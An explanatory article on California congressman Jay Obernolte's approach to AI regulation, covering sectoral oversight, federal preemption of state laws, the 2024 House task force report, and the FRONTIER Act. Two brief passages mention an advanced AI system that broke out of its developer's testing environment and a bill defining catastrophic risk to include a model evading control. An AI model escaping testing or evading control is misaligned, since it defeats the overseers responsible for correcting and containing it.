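# Jay Obernolte and the campaign for a federal AI law that overrides state laws

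## Who Jay Obernolte is and how he thinks AI should be regulated

Jay Obernolte is a Republican congressman from California and one of the main authors of AI legislation in the US House of Representatives. He wants Congress to set national rules for AI, let existing agencies regulate most uses within their industries, and bar states from regulating whatever Congress reserves for itself. He promoted this approach in 2024 as co-chair of a House task force on AI with the Democrat Ted Lieu, in 2025 as a supporter of a failed proposal to ban enforcement of state AI laws, and in 2026 as co-author of two federal AI bills with the Democrat Lori Trahan.

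### Career and offices

Obernolte's influence rests first on training that almost nobody else in Congress has. He earned an engineering degree from the California Institute of Technology in 1992 and a master's degree in AI from the University of California, Los Angeles, in 1997. According to *Congressman Jay Obernolte on the Future of U.S. AI Regulation*, a podcast from the Washington think tank CSIS, he is the only current member with an advanced degree in AI. In 1990, while still a student, he founded the video game developer FarSight Studios, and video games have become his usual example of a harmless use of AI.

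Obernolte was mayor of Big Bear Lake, a mountain town, before spending six years in the California State Assembly and entering the US House in January 2021. When AI's sudden advance drew Congress's attention, he became the House Republicans' leader on the issue, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Leader Obernolte to Steer Policy Push in Incoming Congress*. In the same article, Craig Albright, a lobbyist for the software industry group BSA, warned that Obernolte would still have to persuade others in the leadership to take up AI issues.

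Obernolte joined that leadership in April 2026, when House Republicans elected him chair of their policy committee. He also chairs the research and technology subcommittee of the House Science Committee and sits on Energy and Commerce, the committee that first passed the 2025 ban on state AI laws. He builds relationships with Democrats through a monthly bipartisan dinner club that he hosts on Capitol Hill (Urbach, *Obernolte*, 2026).

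Obernolte won re-election in California's 23rd district in November 2026, according to AP's *Republican Jay Obernolte wins reelection to U.S. House*. *5 races that changed the face of California's congressional delegation* (Miller, 2026) reports that the state's voters ousted five Republican incumbents, leaving four Republicans in the delegation, the fewest in 90 years. Nationally, Democrats flipped at least 44 seats, according to The Highland County Press' *Jim Jordan to be U.S. House minority leader; Emmer remains GOP whip*, and they take over the House on January 3, 2027.

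The majority party holds every committee and subcommittee chair, so Obernolte will lose his. The policy chair is a party office, so he could in principle keep it in the minority. House Republicans began choosing their new leaders on November 10 by electing Jim Jordan of Ohio minority leader, Parry and Castro (2026) reported in *Jim Jordan elected House Minority Leader after GOP midterm losses*. It is unclear whether Obernolte will stay on as policy chair and which committee seats he will have.

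### Preemption and sectoral regulation

Obernolte's position involves federal preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same matter. Preemption follows from the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, under which a valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state law. Congress can set a floor, a minimum that states may exceed, or a ceiling, which forbids states to add anything. It can also forbid state rules without supplying any federal ones, as the 2025 ban would have done.

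Under sectoral regulation, each federal agency regulates AI in its own industry. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles AI in medical devices, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration handles AI in cars, and the Federal Aviation Administration handles AI in aircraft. The alternative is a single AI regulator with authority across all industries. A country can choose either system whether or not it preempts state AI laws.

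Obernolte wants sectoral regulation and preemption together. According to MeriTalk, he said at a February 2026 summit held by Incompas, a trade association, that Congress should tell the states which matters count as interstate commerce, and are therefore reserved to the federal government under Article I of the Constitution, and should leave them free to experiment outside those limits. Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a 'long-term solution,' lawmaker says* (2026) reports that he told the news outlet Nextgov/FCW on the sidelines of the summit that the preemption and the federal rules should come in the same piece of legislation. Nearly every AI product crosses state lines, so Article I gives Congress wide room to act but does little to show where it should stop. The boundary is therefore less settled than the constitutional language suggests, and will depend on what Congress decides.

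### Outcomes, not tools

The sectoral half of Obernolte's programme rests on his view that lawmakers must name a harm before they regulate. When technology leaders were calling for a halt to AI development, he told Fox News that Congress had to be explicit about its goals before it built any regulatory framework. The Ripon Society's *Obernolte Discusses the Future of Artificial Intelligence* reports a dinner talk he gave after taking on the task force. He argued that government's proper role is to protect consumers from harm, so legislators should agree on which harms they want to prevent and write rules against those.

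From this he gets the slogan he has repeated most often since, that government should regulate outcomes and not tools. He explained it most fully in August 2025 in *A balanced vision for regulating AI*, an interview with Humpton for the podcast of Siemens USA, the industrial company she headed. He told her that AI is a very powerful tool but still just a tool, and that nobody can judge its risk without knowing what someone means to do with it.

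He added that AI is hard to define and claimed, wrongly, that no federal statute had defined it. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 contains a definition. His practical worry is still reasonable, because a law that attaches duties to "AI" has to cover an enormous range of software, most of it routine.

Obernolte also thinks that the riskier a use of AI is, the stricter the rules should be. He nearly always makes the point by comparing a medical implant with a video game, and the implant is also his best case for thinking that existing law already covers a good deal. Suppose a company trains a model to interpret heart rhythms and wants to put it in a pacemaker. Before selling the pacemaker, the company must satisfy the FDA that it is safe and effective, whether or not it contains AI. The FDA has to find out how often this model misreads a heartbeat and what then happens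 to the patient, but it doesn't have to settle whether AI in general is dangerous. If the company puts the same model into a game, a misreading affects only a player's score, so there is no reason for an agency to approve the product.

Obernolte offers the FDA's record as proof that this already works. In the Siemens interview, he cited more than a thousand applications for AI in medical devices. Six months later, at the Incompas summit, MeriTalk quoted him as saying "thousands of permits", a looser and perhaps inflated figure. Either way, the example supports his complaint that Americans wrongly believe AI is unregulated, at least for medical devices, where Congress long ago gave an agency the power to keep a product off the market. Many other industries have no regulator with that power.

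His last step is to strengthen existing agencies instead of creating a new one. He told Humpton that it would be far easier to teach the FDA what it does not yet know about AI than to teach a new agency what the FDA has learned over decades about patient safety.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests advanced AI models, would do the teaching. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. Obernolte wants Congress to establish CAISI in law and have it build what he calls a regulatory toolbox of standards and testing methods, which it would give to each sector's regulator. In the pacemaker case, CAISI might supply a method for testing how a model behaves on unfamiliar data, and the FDA would decide what result is good enough for a heart patient.

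Ami Bera, a California Democrat and physician who served on the task force, is an ally of Obernolte's but has pointed to a difficulty with the sectoral approach. The Ripon Society's *Obernolte, Bera Discuss Future of AI, Bipartisan Task Force* (2025) describes a February 2025 event where the two appeared together. Bera observed that an algorithm approved today could be totally different a year later, and that one tested on patients in San Francisco might not work in a small rural hospital in Alabama. A new AI agency would face exactly the same problem, so this is not a reason to reject the sectoral approach. But in addition to regulatory tools, the FDA needs the staff and authority to keep checking a product after approval.

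Obernolte regularly contrasts his approach with the European Union's. He says the EU has created a new AI regulator and will require a second licence for all but the lowest-risk uses. This overstates the European law. As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act added requirements for AI in medical devices but left the existing device-approval bodies to check them, and it requires no approval for most systems outside its high-risk categories.

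In the earlier Ripon Society talk, he also criticized Europe for pretending it could pass one act and be done. He called that a fool's errand and proposed passing ten bills a year, every year. By 2026 he was seeking a broad federal framework of his own. That fits his earlier position if the framework is only the first of many laws, though it is a noticeable change of scale.

### The trouble with general-purpose models

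The main objection to a purely sectoral system is that it leaves gaps in the oversight of general-purpose models. The FDA regulates pacemakers, but it is much less obvious which agency is responsible for a chatbot that will discuss heart medication, tax law and explosives. A regulator whose authority begins when a product enters its industry also acts too late to address any danger that arises while a company is still building or testing the model.

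In the interview with Humpton, Obernolte contrasted a chatbot with a pair of factory robot arms working behind caution tape. The arms can go wrong in only a few ways, and quality control on whatever they build deals with most of them. With the chatbot, he said, "you have no idea about risks". It might help someone make a biological weapon, push a teenager towards suicide or show racial bias. He concluded that a sectoral approach lets regulators treat industrial and consumer AI differently. It does, but it leaves open which regulator would be responsible for the risk of a biological weapon.

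In 2026 Lieu, Obernolte's former co-chair, disputed the claim that the government already has the tools it needs. He pointed to June 12, when the Commerce Department, fearing catastrophic cybersecurity incidents, issued an export control directive that led to Anthropic's two most powerful models going offline. He argued that the department had improvised with a trade tool that wasn't designed for AI emergencies. The following month Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited an advanced system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment. No customer was using that system in a hospital or a car, so it didn't belong to any sector.

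Obernolte has responded mostly with legislation. Houchin was speaking in support of the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23, 2026. The bill would give the largest developers of the most advanced models duties including independent audits and incident reports, regardless of how those models are later used. In his office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte defended the bill as a focused measure that would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and give developers clear rules.

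This is a sensible reply, but it means accepting much of the objection, because a rule that applies because of what a model is and who built it is a rule about the tool. One could defend the slogan by saying that mass death is also an outcome, and that no existing agency is in a position to prevent it. That is probably the most charitable way to fit the bill to his philosophy, but he did not make this argument for the bill that day.

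### From evil robots to catastrophic risk

For years Obernolte began discussions of AI risk by setting aside science-fiction scenarios. In *Digital data guardrails are the first step in regulating AI*, an op-ed of May 16, 2023, he attributed the ideas of robot uprisings and machine-made nuclear apocalypse to films, sensational news and "our own worst imaginations" (Obernolte, 2023). He wrote that the real risks were more abstract but just as concerning. A Washington Post item of May 17, excerpted on the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *In the News* page, noted that he had said many times that the biggest risk was not an army of evil robots with red laser eyes.

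In the Ripon Society talk, Obernolte mentioned the robots again and then listed the risks that did worry him. He said AI could defeat digital privacy by piecing personal data back together, which would let whoever held the data model people's behaviour and influence it. AI could also spread disinformation. And because it makes everyone more productive, it would also make people who mean harm more productive, a concern that covers fraud and much else.

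Job loss worries him much less. He told Humpton that he was "100-percent confident" that AI would create many more jobs than it displaced, as he believes the printing press and the internet did, though he also called for retraining and a stronger safety net for people who lose out. In his main example, AI generates shows in real time for each viewer, which he concludes will create many more jobs for scriptwriters. He did not explain why more scriptwriters would be needed if AI could generate the shows.

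Obernolte has put more emphasis on catastrophic risk since 2023, and this change was under way before the 2026 bills. In August 2025 he was still blaming the Terminator films for public pessimism, but in the same conversation he listed biological weapons among the things a regulator must worry about with chatbots. By the summer of 2026 he was sponsoring rules on catastrophic risk. According to BillTrack50's summary, the FRONTIER Act defines that risk to include serious harm from a model evading control, which is a less dramatic version of the scenario he used to dismiss.

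When the first draft appeared in June, the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised its attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed its preemption of state law, ArcaMax reported. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, later faulted the revised text for dealing too narrowly with catastrophic risks, according to the Revolving Door Project.

It is harder to judge how far his own beliefs have shifted. The bills are a compromise with a Democrat, and he has said that any substantive AI law needs 60 votes in the Senate and so must be bipartisan. To win those votes, a federal law that displaces state rules on dangerous models also has to replace them with something. He could therefore have good reasons to write rules against loss of control while still thinking it unlikely. He doesn't give a probability of extinction or call it impossible in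 any of these statements. In 2023 he denied that a robot uprising was the biggest risk, and he could still believe that while voting for audits.

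## The House task force report of December 2024 and what became of it

On February 20, 2024, Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, set up a House task force on AI, which gave Obernolte his first chance to win colleagues over to these views. Attempts to pass AI legislation had stalled after a year of forums and proposals, according to Reuters' *US House forms AI task force as legislative push stalls* (2024). The task force's members would study AI and recommend what Congress should do. They would not write bills, as GZERO Media's *House launches bipartisan AI task force* explained.

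### An even split

Johnson and Jeffries each appointed 12 members from the committees with a stake in AI policy, and named Obernolte chair and Lieu co-chair (Office of Speaker Mike Johnson, 2024). Neither party could outvote the other, as the majority can on an ordinary House committee, so the members had to soften or leave out whatever they couldn't agree on. They ranged from Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez on the left to Darrell Issa on the right, and seven of the 24 came from California. Obernolte and Lieu later recalled that the members together sat on 20 House committees and consulted more than 100 experts (Office of Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership*, 2026).

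Lieu, who calls himself a "recovering Computer Science major", was a natural partner for Obernolte. When the task force began, Lieu said that regulating AI would not be an easy, quick or one-time job. Obernolte has a similar view, that Congress should pass many small laws over many years.

Lieu and Obernolte had disagreed more at first about who should regulate AI. In a New York Times op-ed of January 2023, Lieu called for a dedicated federal agency, arguing that an agency can act faster than Congress and correct its mistakes more easily. Obernolte has always preferred to strengthen existing agencies, and the report adopted his position.

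### What the members recommended

The task force delivered its report on December 17, 2024. It has more than 250 pages, with 66 findings and 89 recommendations in 15 chapters on subjects from national security to farming. The members wanted Congress to follow seven principles: work out which AI problems are new, promote innovation, protect people from harm, make good use of AI in government, rely on sectoral regulators, proceed incrementally and keep humans at the centre of policy.

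The most important principle concerns novelty. When someone proposes a rule for AI, Congress should ask whether AI has created the problem, made an old one worse or left it much as it was. For example, the law against discrimination in lending still applies when a lender discriminates with an algorithm. Congress may need to help the regulator detect the violation, but it doesn't need to ban the same conduct again. Obernolte drew on this reasoning when he told reporters that AI was "already largely regulated" in the United States, a remark reported in Insurance Journal's *US House Task Force Releases ‘Blueprint’ for Federal AI Responsibility* (2024).

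Many of the 89 recommendations are only that Congress monitor, study or support something, but others are more definite. In the chapter on government, the members recommended requiring federal agencies to notify people of AI's role in governmental functions. A person denied benefits would then learn of any part an algorithm played in the decision, and could hardly contest that part without knowing about it.

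The civil rights chapter deals with similar decisions. The members wanted humans to look for and correct flaws whenever an organization uses AI to make highly consequential decisions about people. They also asked Congress to give regulators the tools and expertise to handle AI in their own sectors. Obernolte later proposed a similar role for CAISI in supporting the FDA.

The task force asked Congress to support the development of liability standards for AI in health care, but it did not propose any itself. If a doctor follows a mistaken diagnosis from an AI system, the patient might blame the doctor, the hospital or the developer, and existing law offers little guidance on how to divide the responsibility.

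They were just as cautious about copyright. They favoured clarifying the law but noted that several disputes were already before the courts. Courtney Radsch of the Center for Journalism and Liberty strongly disagreed with this approach. In a statement collected in *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024), she argued that years of litigation would give an industry built on theft time to establish itself.

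The members admitted to large omissions. They had not fully explored antitrust, critical infrastructure, environmental effects, law enforcement or international cooperation, among other subjects.

### The chapter on preemption

The chapter on preemption mostly describes options rather than recommending one. According to Lawfare's summary, Congress could impose uniform rules on every state, prohibit state action on AI for a set time, or set minimum or maximum standards. Congress could also combine these methods, displacing some state laws on a subject and leaving others in place.

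The main argument for preemption was that a developer selling the same product in every state would have one set of rules to follow, which matters most to small companies that can't afford to track fifty legislatures. But the members also recognized that states can tailor their laws to local needs and try approaches that Congress might later copy or avoid.

The task force also warned that preemption requires precise definitions. If Congress displaced every state law "relating to AI", an insurer that sets its prices with a machine-learning model might claim exemption from state insurance rules that have nothing to do with AI. If Congress defined AI too narrowly, states could regulate the same systems under another name. Obernolte has had to deal with this drafting problem in every preemption proposal since.

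The chapter ends by recommending only that Congress commission a study of the federal and state laws that already affect AI in each sector. The members did not say whether Congress should preempt any state laws.

People on opposite sides could therefore use the chapter to support their positions. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation, said it showed the benefits of replacing the state patchwork with a national framework. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union concluded from it that federal law should set minimum standards that states can add to. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who wanted Congress to act against state AI laws, complained that the task force "completely punts" on the issue. He warned that this could make its other recommendations irrelevant, because states would adopt their own rules in 2025.

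Thierer's description was the most accurate, and it shows how far Obernolte has moved beyond what he could get 23 colleagues to sign. Within five months of the report, he was supporting a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, and in June 2026 he proposed barring states from regulating how companies develop AI models. The task force had listed a temporary ban as an option for Congress but had not recommended it. A survey of existing law would have been most useful before such a ban, when Congress could still have used it to decide which state laws to displace.

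### Catastrophic risk and frontier models

The report has no chapter on frontier models, and the members proposed no audits, incident reports or other special duties for the companies that build them. They came closest in a chapter on open and closed systems. Anyone can download and modify an open model, so its developer can't recall it if it proves dangerous. The members found limited evidence for restricting open models and recommended that Congress keep monitoring the risks.

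The task force's members generally wanted Congress to respond to demonstrable harms before speculative ones. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which promotes technological growth, praised them for this and for rejecting "AI doom" scenarios. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, a group that campaigned for strong safety rules, was also pleased, because the members had accepted that some AI risks are new and called for more work on standards and evaluations.

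Waiting for a demonstrated harm is a reasonable policy for most software, but it is much harder to defend for biological attacks, because the attack that demonstrated the harm would be the disaster the policy is supposed to prevent. Monitoring and evaluation help only if someone has the power to act on a bad result, and the report did not specify who would have that power.

Zweifel-Keegan wrote in *A view from DC* that the draft bill Obernolte released with Trahan in June 2026 focused on catastrophic risk. The bill left out copyright in AI training and discrimination by AI models, both of which the task force had discussed.

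### Too vague, or suitably modest?

Axios' *House unveils bipartisan AI report* (2024) described the document as mostly broad principles, with few prescriptive solutions. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of the AI industry, said the task force members had touched on many harms but offered "few meaningful policy recommendations" to address them, and that they strongly favored adopting AI even where its benefits were unproven.

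Amina Fazlullah of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, supported the proposals on AI literacy and child sexual abuse material, but called the sectoral approach insufficient because it is "ex-post", meaning it deals with harms after they occur. She wanted transparency requirements and safety measures early in development, and a federal floor that states could exceed.

Her criticism is unfair to regulators such as the FDA that review products before sale, but it fits the general-purpose chatbots that many children use.

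In *House AI Report Lays the Foundation for a Clear, Credible U.S. Vision*, Omaar and Castro (2024) saw the same restraint as a strength. They said that disjointed initiatives with conflicting priorities had hurt federal AI policy, and welcomed the attempt to give lawmakers a common framework. In a separate statement, Castro praised the members for specifying what to regulate, who should do it and how. His praise is fair on the choice of regulators but otherwise generous, since the report leaves liability, copyright and preemption unresolved.

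Obernolte had anticipated the charge of vagueness when he presented the report. He told reporters it would be foolish to assume that Congress knew enough to pass one big bill and be finished, according to Route Fifty's *House AI Task Force recommends sector-specific regs in final report* (2024). The task force had instead divided the job into "bite-sized pieces". This is a good answer to anyone who wanted a comprehensive law at once, but it means the report's value depends on whether Congress passes the pieces.

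### NAIRR and the CREATE AI Act

The part of the report that Obernolte has pushed furthest is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers computing power, data, software and training. Advanced AI research can require more computing power than a university can afford, which leaves much of it to large companies. The National Science Foundation (NSF) has run NAIRR as a pilot since January 2024. The CREATE AI Act would make it permanent by law, so it would no longer depend on the NSF's willingness to continue the pilot.

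The House Science Committee approved an earlier version of the bill in September 2024, three months before the report came out (Axios, 2024), but Congress never passed it. According to Barnabi, in *House Task Force on AI releases 273-page report of policy recommendations*, Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat on the task force, said on the report's release that it recommended writing NAIRR into law. The report actually recommended only that Congress examine what NAIRR could provide.

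Obernolte and Beyer introduced the current version on March 26, 2025. The Science Committee approved it 29–0 on June 25, 2026. Before the vote, the committee adopted technical changes from Obernolte and an amendment from Valerie Foushee, another task force member, to make NAIRR's resources work together. In early September, LegiScan's *US HB2385* (2025) still listed the vote as the bill's latest action. Even if the bill becomes law, NAIRR will need money every year, and a permanent programme with a small budget could do less for researchers than a well-funded pilot.

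### NIST and CAISI

Obernolte is well placed to pursue the rest of this work through his research and technology subcommittee, because the Science Committee oversees both the NSF and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency that houses CAISI. The task force wanted more research on how to evaluate AI systems and more federal support for technical standards. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave CAISI a larger role in this work, including testing frontier models for national security risks. The subcommittee held a hearing on the plan in January 2026.

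The full committee approved the AI Security and Innovation Act on the same day as the CREATE AI Act. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) described the bill as a measure on a federal AI security center. According to House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills*, the committee adopted substitute text written by Obernolte, along with amendments from Foushee and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who had served on the task force.

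According to House Science Committee Republicans, Obernolte offered and then withdrew an amendment that would have let the center hire enough technical experts to carry out its mission. Staffing matters to his plan to have CAISI equip the sectoral regulators, because the center will have to compete for experts with AI companies that pay far more.

The two bills were part of a package of ten, most of which passed unanimously. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, hoped the House would take them up before the end of the Congress. She also complained, according to her office, that Republicans had blocked or excluded Democratic proposals on young people's exposure to AI, data centres and community colleges. The package's bipartisan support depended partly on leaving such subjects out.

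### The American Leadership in AI Act

On April 27, 2026, Obernolte and Lieu introduced the American Leadership in AI Act, which draws on the report. It combines more than 20 bipartisan proposals, many from bills other members had already written. It would direct NIST to promote best practices for safety and security, expand shared research resources, update the rules for agencies' use of AI, and fund education and research on jobs. It would also raise penalties for AI-enabled fraud and impersonation, give victims of deepfakes better legal remedies, and support whistleblowers who expose AI risks.

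The standards in the bill are voluntary, and the summary from Ted Lieu's office mentions neither preemption nor binding duties for frontier developers. Obernolte pursued both with Trahan. His work with Lieu has made the most progress on measures that help the government understand and use AI, where the parties have less to disagree about.

Putting so many proposals in one bill is somewhat at odds with Obernolte's case for bite-sized pieces. It may help minor measures that would never get their own vote, but an objection to any one proposal can hold up the rest. House Science Committee Republicans' *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation* lists the committee's ten bills from June. They covered some of the same subjects, including AI education and the reporting of flaws in AI systems, but the package itself was not among them.

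Of the task force's recommendations, the one that most clearly became law was that Congress counter deepfakes. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The task force deserves little credit for the law, because senators had introduced the bill six months before the report came out.

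Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends will expire, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next one. The CREATE AI Act would start with support in both parties, since LegiScan counted 26 Democratic and nine Republican sponsors.

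## The 2025 moratorium on state AI laws and his case for preemption

The task force had left the question of preemption open, but Obernolte took a public position within two months of its report. At a technology conference in February 2025, he called AI "very clearly an interstate commerce issue", according to Route Fifty's *Lawmaker warns of 'patchwork' state AI laws* (2025). He urged Congress to act before the states went any further, and he has made much the same case since.

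### Interstate commerce

The claim about interstate commerce is strong for how companies build AI models but weaker for how people use them. A developer trains a model once and sells access to it everywhere, so one state's rules on training also affect customers in the other 49. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank that considered the 2025 moratorium far too broad, agrees in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* that frontier development is largely interstate commerce and would ideally be a federal responsibility.

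States have traditionally been responsible for protecting their residents' health and safety, and many uses of AI fall within that responsibility. The Institute for Law & AI makes a comparison with aviation. When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it stopped states from regulating "rates, routes, or services" but left alone their laws on airport zoning and damaged luggage. Some uses of AI are even more local. For example, a state legislature might want rules on whether the state's judges can draft opinions with AI, which is hardly commerce.

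Obernolte knew that the line between state and federal oversight was hard to draw. In Route Fifty's *Lawmaker favors ‘issue by issue’ approach to AI regulation* (2025), he asked whether states or the federal government should oversee insurers that use AI to set their rates. He wanted Congress to settle such questions "issue by issue" and fix its mistakes in later bills. This method is sensible and close to what the institute recommends, but it is very different from the moratorium he supported three months later.

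### Two people in a garage

Obernolte argues that Google has "buildings full of lawyers" to deal with state rules, while "two people in a garage trying to start the next Google" do not. Investors predictably agree with him. Support from Jared Polis, Colorado's Democratic governor, is more persuasive because he made the same complaint while signing a state AI law. *1,000 AI Bills* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025), which argues for preemption, quotes his 2024 warning that a patchwork of state laws would create a "complex compliance regime" and deter competition.

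The size of the patchwork is less clear. At a House hearing on May 21, 2025, Obernolte said that states had introduced over a thousand AI bills that year. Moments later he described companies having to deal with "a thousand different state laws", according to the transcript in Tech Policy Press' *US House Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on AI Regulation*. Most bills never become laws, and that November the Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), a group of left-wing Democrats, put the year's total at around 100 measures adopted in 38 states.

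Many of the bills would not have burdened small startups either. Frazier and Thierer thought that most would regulate AI in some way, but also found bills meant only to study or promote its use in government. At the end of 2025, the Institute for Law & AI judged that the state laws then in effect placed no significant burden on companies developing or deploying AI. It added that regulating a new technology too early can lock in bad rules. Obernolte's case therefore depended mostly on what the states might do next.

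Critics also disputed who would benefit from preemption. In *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, conceded that small firms' worries about cost might be partly justified, but pointed out that the largest companies had lobbied for the moratorium and stood to gain at least as much. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told senators that he could hardly imagine complying with fifty sets of rules. Obernolte could still be right that the same rules hurt start-ups more, but it is harder to defend his claim at the hearing that the moratorium was not a gift to Big Tech.

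His argument is strongest against laws like Colorado's, which put duties on businesses that merely use AI in decisions such as hiring. Hardly any small company can afford to build a frontier model, so his argument is weakest against laws on those models. Yet the laws he proposed to displace in June 2026 were the ones on developing models.

### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

The two best-known state bills on frontier models came from Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco who had served with Obernolte in the California legislature. One of them, SB 1047, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to develop or took very large amounts of computing power to train, according to Legal Dive. The bill would have required developers to test whether a model was likely to cause mass deaths, endanger public infrastructure or enable severe cyberattacks, and to keep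 the ability to shut it down.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) reported that Zoe Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in Congress had opposed the bill, partly because methods for understanding AI's risks were "still in their infancy". Newsom objected to the bill's focus on the largest models, but he also wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted, especially if Congress did not act.

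Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which relies much more on disclosure. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing such risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, according to MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation. Smaller frontier developers face lighter transparency requirements. Before passing the bill, legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. SB 53 would not cover two people starting a company in a garage unless they trained a frontier model.

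Obernolte appears to have said little in public about what either bill required and does not seem to have taken a position on SB 53. He has talked instead about Wiener's reasons for writing such bills, telling Route Fifty in February 2025 that Wiener had said he felt "obligated" to propose AI rules because Congress had done so little. Obernolte took this as evidence that even state legislators who write AI laws would prefer a federal one.

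Wiener instead argued that states should be free to act until Congress did. In a February 2026 speech in Washington, he called the Republicans' approach to preemption "ham handed," according to Route Fifty's *California senator dings ‘ham handed’ approach to AI preemption* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reported that he also thought SB 53 would make a good national standard. He and Obernolte would both accept a national law on frontier models, and they mainly disagree about what states can do until one passes. SB 53 itself preempts some local rules by stopping California's cities and counties from adding their own on frontier models, but California set statewide rules at the same time.

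### Who should go first

Obernolte believes Congress must legislate before the states do because of its failure to pass a data privacy law. One state after another passed its own, and at the May hearing he claimed that the states had become so attached to their frameworks that they were now the main opponents of a federal one. His claim has some merit. In 2022 Nancy Pelosi, a Californian who was then Speaker of the House, held back a bipartisan privacy bill partly because it would have weakened California's protections.

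Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said Republicans had refused, at the tech industry's request, to move a privacy bill in 2024. Darren Soto, a Florida Democrat, blamed the Speaker and other Republican leaders.

The most damaging objection to Obernolte's case was that Congress had nothing to replace the state laws with. In 2024 it passed four of more than 220 AI bills, while the states passed more than 130, according to The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states' AI regulations* (2025). Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who had served on the task force, complained that Congress had enacted none of the group's proposals and argued that a moratorium would guarantee more inaction.

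Obernolte, by contrast, thought a moratorium would push everyone to negotiate. It would have given states and consumer groups a reason to want a federal law, but for ten years the companies asking for uniform rules would already have had what they wanted most. Ocasio-Cortez's prediction was therefore more plausible. Obernolte had come close to saying so in February, when he warned that "we can't preempt something with nothing".

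### What the moratorium would have barred

The idea of a moratorium came from Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who proposed a "learning period" in May 2024. His version would have limited both new federal and new state mandates, according to Hendrix's *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (2025). House Republicans dropped the limit on federal mandates and extended the moratorium to existing state laws. Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition* (2025) reported that Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said the language came from Obernolte and other task force members.

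The moratorium would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, though states could still have passed such laws. It exempted laws that helped companies deploy AI and general laws that did not single out AI. Before the House voted, Republicans also exempted laws with criminal penalties and narrowed the ban to AI "entered into interstate commerce", according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*.

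Under the moratorium, a state could still have sued a company whose chatbot cheated customers, using a fraud law that covers every business. But New York could not have enforced its requirement that chatbots have a protocol for users who talk about harming themselves, because that rule is specifically about AI. The Markup counted more than 20 California laws from the previous year alone that the state could no longer have enforced.

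Obernolte relied heavily on the exemption for general laws. He told anyone who thought the moratorium would override consumer protection to "read the freaking bill". He was right that ordinary fraud laws would survive, but it was unclear which other laws counted as general. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, for example, bans the unauthorized copying of a musician's voice by any technology, though legislators plainly passed it because of AI. The Institute for Law & AI expected courts to disagree about whether such laws are general. The task force had warned about this kind of drafting problem five months earlier.

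### From the markup to the Senate

Republicans put the moratorium in a budget reconciliation bill because the Senate can pass one by a simple majority. They held 53 seats, and an ordinary bill needs 60 votes. The Senate's Byrd rule requires each provision of a reconciliation bill to be about spending or revenue and to have more than an incidental effect on the budget.

The moratorium was attached to $500 million for modernizing federal computer systems with AI, and Obernolte argued that it would "safeguard" the money, according to Inside Global Tech's *House Republicans Push for 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws* (2025). He later told the May 21 hearing that it would be "nonsensical" to spend the money while state laws got in the way. This was a weak justification, because Congress could have exempted the systems that federal agencies buy from state laws without stopping Colorado from regulating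 a private employer.

The House Energy and Commerce Committee began considering the text on May 13 and worked through the night. Pallone's amendment to strike the moratorium failed 24–29, and the committee then approved that part of the bill 29–24, according to its *Full Committee Markup* (2025).

Some Democrats who wanted to strike the moratorium agreed with Obernolte that a patchwork of state laws was a problem. Scott Peters of California supported federal preemption but thought ten years was too long, S&P Global (2025) reported. Lori Trahan, later Obernolte's co-author, agreed that the patchwork was bad for businesses and consumers, according to Privacy Daily's *House Republican AI Moratorium Doesn't Block Consumer Protection Claims* (2025). She told the May 21 hearing that Congress could pass a national framework that protected people and gave companies clarity.

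Forty state attorneys general from both parties signed a letter opposing the moratorium (Gross, 2025, *U.S. House Republicans aim to ban state-level AI laws for 10 years*). The House still passed the reconciliation bill containing the moratorium on May 22, by 215 to 214 with one member voting present (MeriTalk, *AI Regulation Debate Heats Up as House OKs State Preemption Bill*).

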